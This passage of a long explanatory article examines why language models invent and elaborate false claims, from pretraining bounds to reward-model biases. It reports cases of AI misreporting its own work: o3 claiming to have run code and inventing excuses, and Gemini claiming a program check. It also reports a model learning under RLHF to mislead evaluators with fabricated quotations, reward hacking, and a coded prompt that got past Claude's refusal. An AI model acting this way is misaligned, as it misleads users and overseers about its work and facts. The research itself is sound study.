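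A base model that wrote "in autumn" whenever it lacked a birthday's exact date would make fewer factual errors, but it would predict text less accurately, because people who write about birthdays usually give the date. The exactness therefore comes from the documents, and the theorem applies once the model has to match them.

Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" when they argue that test scoring rewards guessing, an argument about later stages of development. They note that omitting details is another way to signal uncertainty, which a choice between answering and saying "I don't know" excludes. They also count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. A biography with one wrong date therefore counts the same as one with ten, so the bound can't measure how much false detail a text contains.

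The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also doesn't explain invented sources. According to the paper, there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to make up books and articles, because most real ones appear many times in the training text, in catalogs, indexes and authors' CVs. The paper suggests that such errors may arise because a model has too little capacity to store every title. In the case of the nonexistent Washington Post article about Jonathan Turley, for example, document imitation can explain why a text in the style of a news summary cites a newspaper and a date, but the theorem doesn't explain why the model invented the article.

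The bound is also hard to apply to the three wrong answers about Adam Kalai's dissertation. Its real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and he completed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT named the right university, was off by one year, and gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". A dissertation probably appears in several catalogs and CVs, so the training data may have included these facts more than once. All three systems had also been through post-training, which the bound doesn't cover.

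The example is better evidence about form. Each invented title would look normal in a library catalog, and each year is plausible for a researcher of Kalai's age. All three chatbots would have been right about the date if they had written "in the 2000s", but people who cite a dissertation give the exact year.

### Objections

*Paper close reading*, which discusses only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, finds it odd to treat writing as a classification problem and doubts that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations. The body of the paper partly answers this, because the bound also covers models that are too weak to represent a pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and found one. V3's error has nothing to do with rare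 facts. The theorem doesn't show how many real hallucinations concern arbitrary facts, so the doubt about their importance is reasonable.

The same post repeats the birthday question with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both abstained. DeepSeek's default model invented a date three times in a row, but abstained when the prompt explicitly offered that option. These results fit the claim that finished chatbots can avoid such errors, and suggest that DeepSeek's model could abstain but did not by default.

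*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that hallucination is not mainly a calibration problem. It accepts that abstention can help, but argues that a model that abstains still fails at the task because its internal picture of the world is incomplete. The model does fail at the task, but abstaining is a much smaller failure for someone who would otherwise receive a false date.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) objects more broadly that a lack of data can't explain why hallucinations persist after further training. It blames self-attention, the mechanism current models use to relate the parts of a text to each other, for producing coherence without access to the world. The pretraining bound doesn't explain why hallucinations persist, which is why Kalai and colleagues offer a separate explanation for later stages. But the bound holds for any architecture,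 so self-attention isn't needed to explain errors in base models.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what pretraining doesn't explain. Naboulsi points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate the two by experiment. He compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions. For questions about obscure but real works, the estimated probability that an answer contained a fabricated citation, or a real one that didn't support the claim, rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training.

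The base models seldom cited anything, so this result is weaker evidence against an explanation based on pretraining than it seems. The base version of OLMo 2, one of the three families, gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. Naboulsi warns against reading the low rate as a sign that base models are more careful. A model that imitates documents would also cite rarely if questions in its training text are seldom followed by formal references. Post-training made the models write in a form that includes citations, which required authors and titles that they often lacked.

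## Why does one false claim lead to more in its support?

A language model continues its own false sentences the same way it continues true ones. After a false claim, it writes roughly what people would write after a true one, which usually includes specific details.

### Details that fit the story

Suppose a language model has written "She was investigated" about a lawmaker whom nobody has accused of anything. News reports usually name the investigator, so "by" is a likely next token, and the sentence then needs an investigator. "The" is likely, then perhaps "Senate", then "ethics", after which "committee" is almost certain. If the model then writes "which found", it has to add a finding. It can write all of these words without any information about the lawmaker.

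The table uses invented numbers for a similar story, starting with a 1% chance that anyone really accused this lawmaker. In this example, half of such accusations lead to an investigation, an ethics committee runs 40% of those investigations, and the lawmaker loses her committee assignments in one in ten of the committee's cases.

| Words added | Chance that the model adds them | Chance that the whole story so far is true |
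|---|---|---|
| "She was accused of sexual harassment" | 30% | 1% |
| "and was investigated" | 70% | 0.5% |
| "by the ethics committee" | 60% | 0.2% |
| "and lost her committee assignments" | 50% | 0.02% |

The middle column stays high because each addition fits the words before it. The last column can never rise, because adding a claim can't make the whole set more likely to be true (the conjunction rule). For example, the investigation has a 50% chance of being real if there was an accusation, but only a 0.5% chance overall.

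City & State noted that Meta AI's stories about different lawmakers were strikingly similar, as would be expected if the details came from typical reports of such scandals. But a model doesn't always stay consistent with what it has written. In two replies, Meta AI first denied finding credible evidence, then described allegations. The reporters' words "sexual harassment" were still part of the text it was continuing, and may have influenced the replies more than the denial did.

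*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains the effect in terms of learned associations. In its example, mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" a more likely continuation, even when that is the wrong answer. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer can strengthen the link to a false continuation in the same way.

### Wrong answers and their justifications

In the best-known experiments on this, from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the last set listed 12 flights between 14 cities and asked whether a traveler could get from one city to another, which was always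 impossible.

Models of this kind can't reliably work out the prime and flight answers in a single step, yet they usually begin with "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 did so 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4%. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer. Zhang and colleagues then started a new session and asked the same model about the false claim in its justification. GPT-4, for instance, answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In the new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

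| Task | GPT-4's wrong answers | False claims in those answers that GPT-4 rejected separately |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 83.4% | 87.0% |

ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and rejected 67% of its own false claims, though only 37% of its false factorizations.

GPT-4 named Senator John P. Hale of New Hampshire as a former student of the University of Pennsylvania. It correctly gave his Senate terms and his degree from Bowdoin College, then added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, it said his alma mater was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania. The first answer had begun with "Yes," so it needed to link Hale to Pennsylvania, and the claim about law school did so without contradicting his Bowdoin degree.

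The separate check sometimes produced more false detail. GPT-4 had wrongly said that Senator Willis Smith of North Carolina attended Dartmouth College. When asked about this again, it confirmed the claim and added that he graduated in 1917.

These error rates don't apply to ordinary questions. All the questions in each set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would do very badly. The separate checks have a similar problem, because a model that tended to answer "no" to questions about divisibility would seem good at spotting its own false factors.

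The comparison also doesn't prove that the opening word caused the false justification. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is easier than deciding whether 9677 is prime, so GPT-4 could succeed at the first and fail at the second for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a causal test in another experiment, where they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions so that the models reasoned before answering. Average error rates fell to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT. The order of writing matters, but reasoning first also gives a model more computation, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of committing to an answer later.

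GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers with this prompt, and 55 of them contained a false step that it rejected when asked separately. A mistake in the reasoning had the same effect as a wrong first word. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because a model is trained to continue correct text from other sources, but in use it continues text that may contain its own mistakes.

### Longer answers and newer models

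Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, even without a step-by-step prompt, so they can test a factor or look for a contradiction first. But they can also build on a mistake in that working. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists failures of these models, including repeated flaws and final answers that contradict the reasoning.

It is unsettled whether reasoning models hallucinate more overall. The same survey describes growing evidence that they do, but also disagreement about models that have gone through full post-training. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 312 papers and company reports. In the 58 sources it examined on this point, no matched comparison established that a change that improved reasoning also made a model less reliable on facts.

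*PHRBench* (2026) tested how models respond to a false statement in their context. It paired 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming with either true or false context, and gave them to 18 models. False context lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58.5% to 46.4%. Models rarely corrected the false statement explicitly and then reached the right answer.

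Because the researchers controlled the context, this is causal evidence that false text leads to wrong answers. But they planted the falsehoods themselves, and a model may treat its own errors differently. GPT-5.2's responses averaged about 45 tokens, so the benchmark is also a weak test of what a model can do when it reasons at length.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied false claims that open models with up to 32 billion parameters wrote themselves in long answers. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported too, by a ratio that rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the one with 8 billion parameters. This correlation may not be causal, since a difficult topic can also produce several errors in a row. It persisted in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which makes that explanation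 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Chakrabarti then intervened while the models were writing. A stronger model scored every candidate for the next token, which gave a measure of disagreement for each candidate x:

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x).

Here p is the probability from the model under test and q the probability from the stronger one. The average of δ, weighted by p, measures how much the models' probabilities differ overall, and the variance of δ measures how unevenly that difference is spread across the candidates. Where the probabilities differed greatly, Chakrabarti adjusted p to reduce the variance while keeping the average the same. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. Making the adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications.

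So the words chosen just after a false claim affect whether another follows. The variance itself may not be the cause, because the adjustment relies on the stronger model's probabilities and may bring in knowledge that the weaker model lacks.

The experiment also suggests why the model can seem confident about later details. Its uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim but halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

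The paper's larger models were not less accurate, despite its title. On one benchmark, the share of unsupported claims from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's share rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's accuracy fell faster over the course of an answer, but it was still far more accurate at the end.

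Errors can also spread from one model to another. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false facts through a chain of four AI agent stages, in which a checkable statement gradually became part of an approved narrative. GPT-4o's ability to detect the falsehoods dropped by 21.1 percentage points over the chain. Checks at each handoff worked much better than the same checks at the end, and reduced the share of surviving falsehoods by 42.2 points.

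### Familiar names and refusals

A chatbot that abstains at the start has no false claim to build on. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains or answers. The mechanism involves features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Some features push the model toward replying that it can't answer, and these are active by default. When a question names someone well documented, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the default ones. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and Claude declines to name his sport.

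The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. Claude then answered that he plays chess. The change removed the refusal without adding any information about Batkin, and the model gave a plausible sport instead.

Claude can make a similar error without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude declined without any features being suppressed.

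A half-familiar name could cause a fabrication. It appears often enough in the training text to activate the familiarity features, which suppress the refusal, but the model may have learned little about the person beyond a profession or field. It then answers with something typical of that field. ChatGPT gave Jonathan Turley's profession correctly but named the wrong university. Meta AI invented stories about state lawmakers but not about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Chuck Schumer, which would also fit this explanation if the state lawmakers' names were only half familiar.

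But nobody has traced the circuits behind those replies, and other cases don't fit this explanation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had no public role, so ChatGPT should have refused to answer about him, yet it falsely described him as a murderer. Anthropic's account of the circuit is also incomplete. Getting an effect often required pushing features far beyond their normal levels, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

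Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related signals in two smaller models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for internal signals that were active almost exclusively for one group. One signal for unknown names was active for "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player, and "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

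Strengthening the signal for unknown names made the smallest Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about such names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the signal for known names made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined to answer. Like Anthropic's interventions, these experiments show that the signals causally affect whether the model answers.

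The signals affect recall as well as refusal. Some parts of a model collect facts associated with a name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name signal, those parts attended less to the name, even for known names.

They also found a separate signal, present just before the answer, that was stronger on average when the answer was wrong. Between one right and one wrong answer, the signal was stronger for the wrong one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They measured this signal without changing it, so the result is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

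A model can continue a sentence it has started even when it has reason to stop. Anthropic studied a coded prompt that tricked Claude into beginning a set of dangerous instructions. Features inside the model that promote grammar and consistency helped keep the sentence going, and Claude refused only when it began the next one. This example involves safety training rather than facts, but a model that has begun a false sentence about a person may finish it for similar reasons.

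### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned, and that recall can produce a falsehood. If so, developers may struggle to use those states to stop a false story before it grows.

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model complete a sentence about where he studied, but it can also lead the model to write that he was born there. Such errors have been called associated hallucinations. For an obscure person like Brenda Johnston, a model may write "Portland" as her birthplace without any strong association between the two, which has been called an unassociated hallucination.

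To distinguish associated from unassociated hallucinations, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model writes the answer. They counted an error as associated if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. Of 12,293 short completions by Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations.

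They then trained simple detectors on the model's internal states. The best one separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, so it was no better than chance at detecting a falsehood like the claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

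Training the model to refuse also worked less well for associated errors than for unassociated ones. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new examples, though it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new examples.

Associated errors made up 14% of completions about the most popular group of subjects and 1% about the least popular. This makes them a plausible source of borrowed detail, such as the crimes that Copilot attributed to the court reporter Martin Bernklau.

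Blocking the name is an intervention, and it shows that associated errors depend on the name much as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues found further support when they disrupted other parts of the process, which affected these errors and correct answers in similar ways. The detector scores are correlations, and they show that several common methods can't detect from these states whether an answer is true, though a different method might. The study tested only short completions by two small models, neither of them a reasoning model.

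The results also cast some doubt on the error signal that Ferrando and colleagues found. That signal may reflect weak recall and miss errors that come from a strong association. Neither study contradicts Zhang's finding that GPT-4 could reject its own false claims. When asked a new question, a model computes a new answer, which may be right even if nothing marked the claim as false when the model first wrote it.

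### Invented work by o3

Models also fabricate claims about their own actions. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. The version Transluce tested could not run code but often said it had.

Transluce's researchers first found examples in their own conversations with o3. They then had another AI model hold many more conversations to draw out similar claims, and used software to analyze the transcripts. In one example, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 gave one along with an account of the tests it had supposedly run. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error, and later said the real prime was lost. In another example, o3 said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

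Each excuse fits the story before it. If o3 had run a test, a copying error would be a reasonable explanation for the wrong number. The false claim about running code makes the excuse a likely continuation, just as "investigated" makes "ethics committee" likely.

Transluce also found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the models differ in many ways, so this is only a correlation. The lab suggested several causes but could not retrain o3 to test them. Training that rewards correct final answers may encourage a model to defend a guess. A model that learned to use a code tool may describe using one when it has none. The software also discards o3's hidden reasoning between turns, so when a user asks how it got an answer, the model no longer has a record and can only write a plausible account.

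Anthropic's work on Claude gives some support to the last suggestion. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1. Inside the model, one path had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. On a harder problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward and produced steps that led to that answer. In these cases, Claude's explanation did not come from a record of how it had reached the answer.

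Other companies' models can do this too. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes a word puzzle about European countries and Turing Award winners, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have checked its answer with a program. Its reasoning had ended on a wrong answer, but it gave the correct one.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. An honest report of that kind would have exposed o3's invented tests, but the paper does not repeat Transluce's study on newer models.

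## Does training on feedback and test scores reward elaboration?

After pretraining, developers train a model to write answers that score well. The scores may come from people's ratings, from tests with right and wrong answers, or from software that checks only the final answer to a problem. Each kind of score can favor a confident fabrication over an admission of ignorance, but it is less clear that any of them rewards added detail itself.

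### Ratings and reward models

In preference training, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual formula for turning scores into a predicted choice is

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

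If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict people's choices as well as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

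A reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including features that tend to accompany good answers, the best known of which is length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a set of rated conversations in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would therefore beat chance. In their reward models, scores rose strongly with length among short answers, then leveled off, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones.

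Raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness when an answer is hard to check, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their scores. The survey describes earlier experiments in which answers grew longer during training through repetition, complex formatting and empty phrases. These add length without adding corroborating detail such as names or dates, so a bias toward length allows invented detail but doesn't require it.

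### Long answers and vague answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length and vagueness separately. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Four open reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

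The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The 33.7% is not directly comparable with Zhao's 58% because the pairs were different. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, whereas in ordinary conversations a longer answer often contains more useful information.

Even so, lengthening can add detail. One of the paper's examples starts with the claim that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, "at least 30 minutes daily" and cortisol levels. A reward model that prefers this version may be responding to its length, its exact figures or its technical words, and the length test doesn't show which.

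The vagueness test is more informative because the two answers were roughly equal in length. Reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, the opposite of what we would expect if they favored specific statements. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of pairs. Three chatbot judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also erred toward vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may penalize them less. Whatever the cause, this is evidence against the idea that preference training rewards specificity for its own sake.

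But the "vague" answers in this test made many broad claims, while the concrete ones explained a single point in depth. One vague answer states that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". Its concrete counterpart explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The reward models may therefore have been responding to the number of topics an answer covered. The test did not compare otherwise identical answers containing "in 2012" and "on 14 June 2012", which would directly test whether the models reward exactness.

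Adding an inquiry, a resignation and a newspaper report to a false story about a lawmaker makes it cover more, and these reward models may well favor that. Changing "in 2015" to "on 3 March 2015" only makes the story more exact, and nothing in the study suggests that this would raise its score.

The human evidence for the vagueness result is also fairly limited. The questions were about language technology research and required expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged the pairs. They agreed most of the time, but they knew what the study was about.

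### Correcting one bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by training the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the preferred one lacked the unwanted feature. When they corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, the preference for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%, and the preference for long ones from 60.1% to 45.2%. They tested the corrected reward models on fixed sets of answers and did not report how a chatbot trained with those models would write.

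That gap can hide a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token:

new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100).

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each setting. The penalty made answers shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so anyone who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the correction had worked.

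Lamparth and colleagues explain this by noting that longer answers and more confident answers both tend to score higher. When one trait no longer raises the score, training favors the other more strongly. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from this kind of substitution, because the difference appears only in what the newly trained model writes. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none was published with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another trait.

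The experiment didn't count details, but it suggests a risk in using a length penalty to reduce them. A model can shorten "It was probably in 2012, though I'm not certain" by dropping the doubt and keeping the year.

Without a length penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so in this setup preference training alone did not make the model more confident. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of training on human ratings because raters penalize "I don't know". The argument is philosophical and includes no experiment. A result from one small model that had already been through post-training can't refute it, but it does show that preference training doesn't automatically make a model more confident. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which preference training reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy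 theories and common misconceptions.

### Exact answers in right-or-wrong tests

The pretraining error bound explains why a base model makes errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist after post-training mainly because of how developers test models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. In the tenth, WildBench, another model scores answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

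The same reasoning applies to how exact an answer is. Kalai and colleagues point out that such grading gives no credit for omitting doubtful details. In the earlier bridge example, the model gives a 90% probability to the bridge having opened in 2012 but has no information about the day. The table shows how large the effect can be by giving the expected score of each answer, assuming that a grader who asks only for the year ignores the rest of the date.

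| Answer | Question asks for the exact date | Question asks for the year |
|---|---|---|
| A full date in 2012 | 0.0025 | 0.9 |
| "In 2012" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

If a question asks for a full date, the year alone earns no points even though it is probably right, so a model can score only by guessing a full date, which will almost certainly be wrong. Adding a day and month when the question asks only for the year doesn't change the score. Because this kind of grading rewards exactness only when the question asks for it, it can explain the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai better than the universities that chatbots added to the wrong titles of his dissertation.

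Accuracy alone can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and apparently left the rest unanswered. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank the older model first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

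The argument doesn't explain how benchmark scores affect training. Developers usually run benchmarks after training a model, so the scores can't change that model directly. They can influence which training methods developers keep, or developers may use similar tasks with the same grading during training. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but they don't measure how much these incentives have changed any particular model. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds no clear answer.

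### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers also use right-or-wrong grading during training. They often train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward them when the final answer matches. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on three hallucination benchmarks and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more. For one pair, they examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had not. They traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning.

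Rewarding only the final answer causes two problems that bear on invented detail. The reward ignores the steps before the answer, so a false statement in the middle is not penalized if the answer is right. A model can also get stuck on a wrong answer, because if every attempt gives that answer, every attempt earns zero and training has no better attempt to reinforce.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text and had not itself gone through this kind of reinforcement learning. One of the three benchmarks has models pick the correct answer from two candidates, so it doesn't measure what they make up when they write.

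Li and Ng's remedy better supports their explanation. They kept the reward for a correct answer and added the average score of the sentences in the reasoning, where a sentence scored +1 if the supplied evidence supported it and −1 if the evidence contradicted it. Models trained this way hallucinated less and did better at mathematics. That suggests the choice of reward matters, and that reinforcement learning doesn't have to increase hallucination.

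Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion with math problems that are unanswerable because they are ambiguous or lack necessary information. Standard reinforcement finetuning could reduce a model's refusals by more than 80%, and the model confidently answered these problems instead. When the researchers made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, so that refusing was sometimes correct, they restored much of the lost tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems.

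### More claims from o3, fewer errors in GPT-5

OpenAI reported in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that o3 made "more claims overall" than its predecessor o1, and therefore more correct claims and more false ones. The difference was small on SimpleQA but large on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, where o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

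If the remaining questions went unanswered, o1 declined to answer 37% of the questions and o3 only 8%. Of the questions they answered, o1 got about 75% right and o3 about 64%. So o3 seems to have answered many questions that o1 would have declined, and gotten a good share of them wrong. A test that scores each question only as right or wrong would still rank o3 higher, because o3 got more questions right overall.

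PersonQA is OpenAI's own test, and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that the company seemed not to have published further details of it. He doubted that the result deserved so many headlines. The result also measures how often o3 answered, not how much detail it put into each answer.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, comes closer to measuring elaboration because it counts claims within each response. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could search the web.

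| Model | False claims | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, of which roughly 1.1 were false. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking, made about 7.5, of which roughly 0.3 were false. The number of claims fell by about 15% and the number of false ones by about 70%, so the improvement came mostly from greater accuracy and only slightly from making fewer claims. These estimates are rough, partly because another model checked the facts, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75% of claims.

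Like o3, gpt-5-thinking is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, so its lower error rate is further evidence that such training doesn't always increase fabrication. OpenAI says it changed the training to reward the model for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, using tasks that were impossible because, for example, a tool was broken or a file was missing. When OpenAI asked about charts but removed the images, o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop in deception came from the new rewards.

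Progress since then seems to have been uneven. According to Aigazine, a news site that cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2, 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were false, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. These figures are secondhand, and the GPT-5 rate is so far below the 4.5% in the table that the two tests can't have been the same. The figures also don't cover the models of late 2026.

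### Convincing evaluators without being more correct

Training on human ratings could make a model's remaining errors more persuasive even if it lowers the error rate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They took a small language model that had learned from examples to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answer, trained it further against a reward model, and compared the two versions.

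Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question, two possible answers, the passage, and the model's choice and its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in that time. In a separate experiment, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

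The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
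|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, but the models were barely more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators chose wrongly between two answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written afterward.

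Wen and colleagues also looked at how the arguments had changed. Both versions of the model fabricated evidence, but the earlier model's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while evaluators found the later model's more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds toward open-access journals, the earlier model gave a general argument for the wrong answer. The later model gave the same answer but supported it with what looked like a quotation that included named researchers, years and sums in the billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason.

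That is the same kind of corroborating detail found in the false stories about real people, and here it made the claim more believable to a reader. But this is one example, and the later model also contradicted itself less and made subtler reasoning errors. The study didn't count names, numbers or quotations, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the evaluators' mistakes.

### Side effect or learned persuasion?

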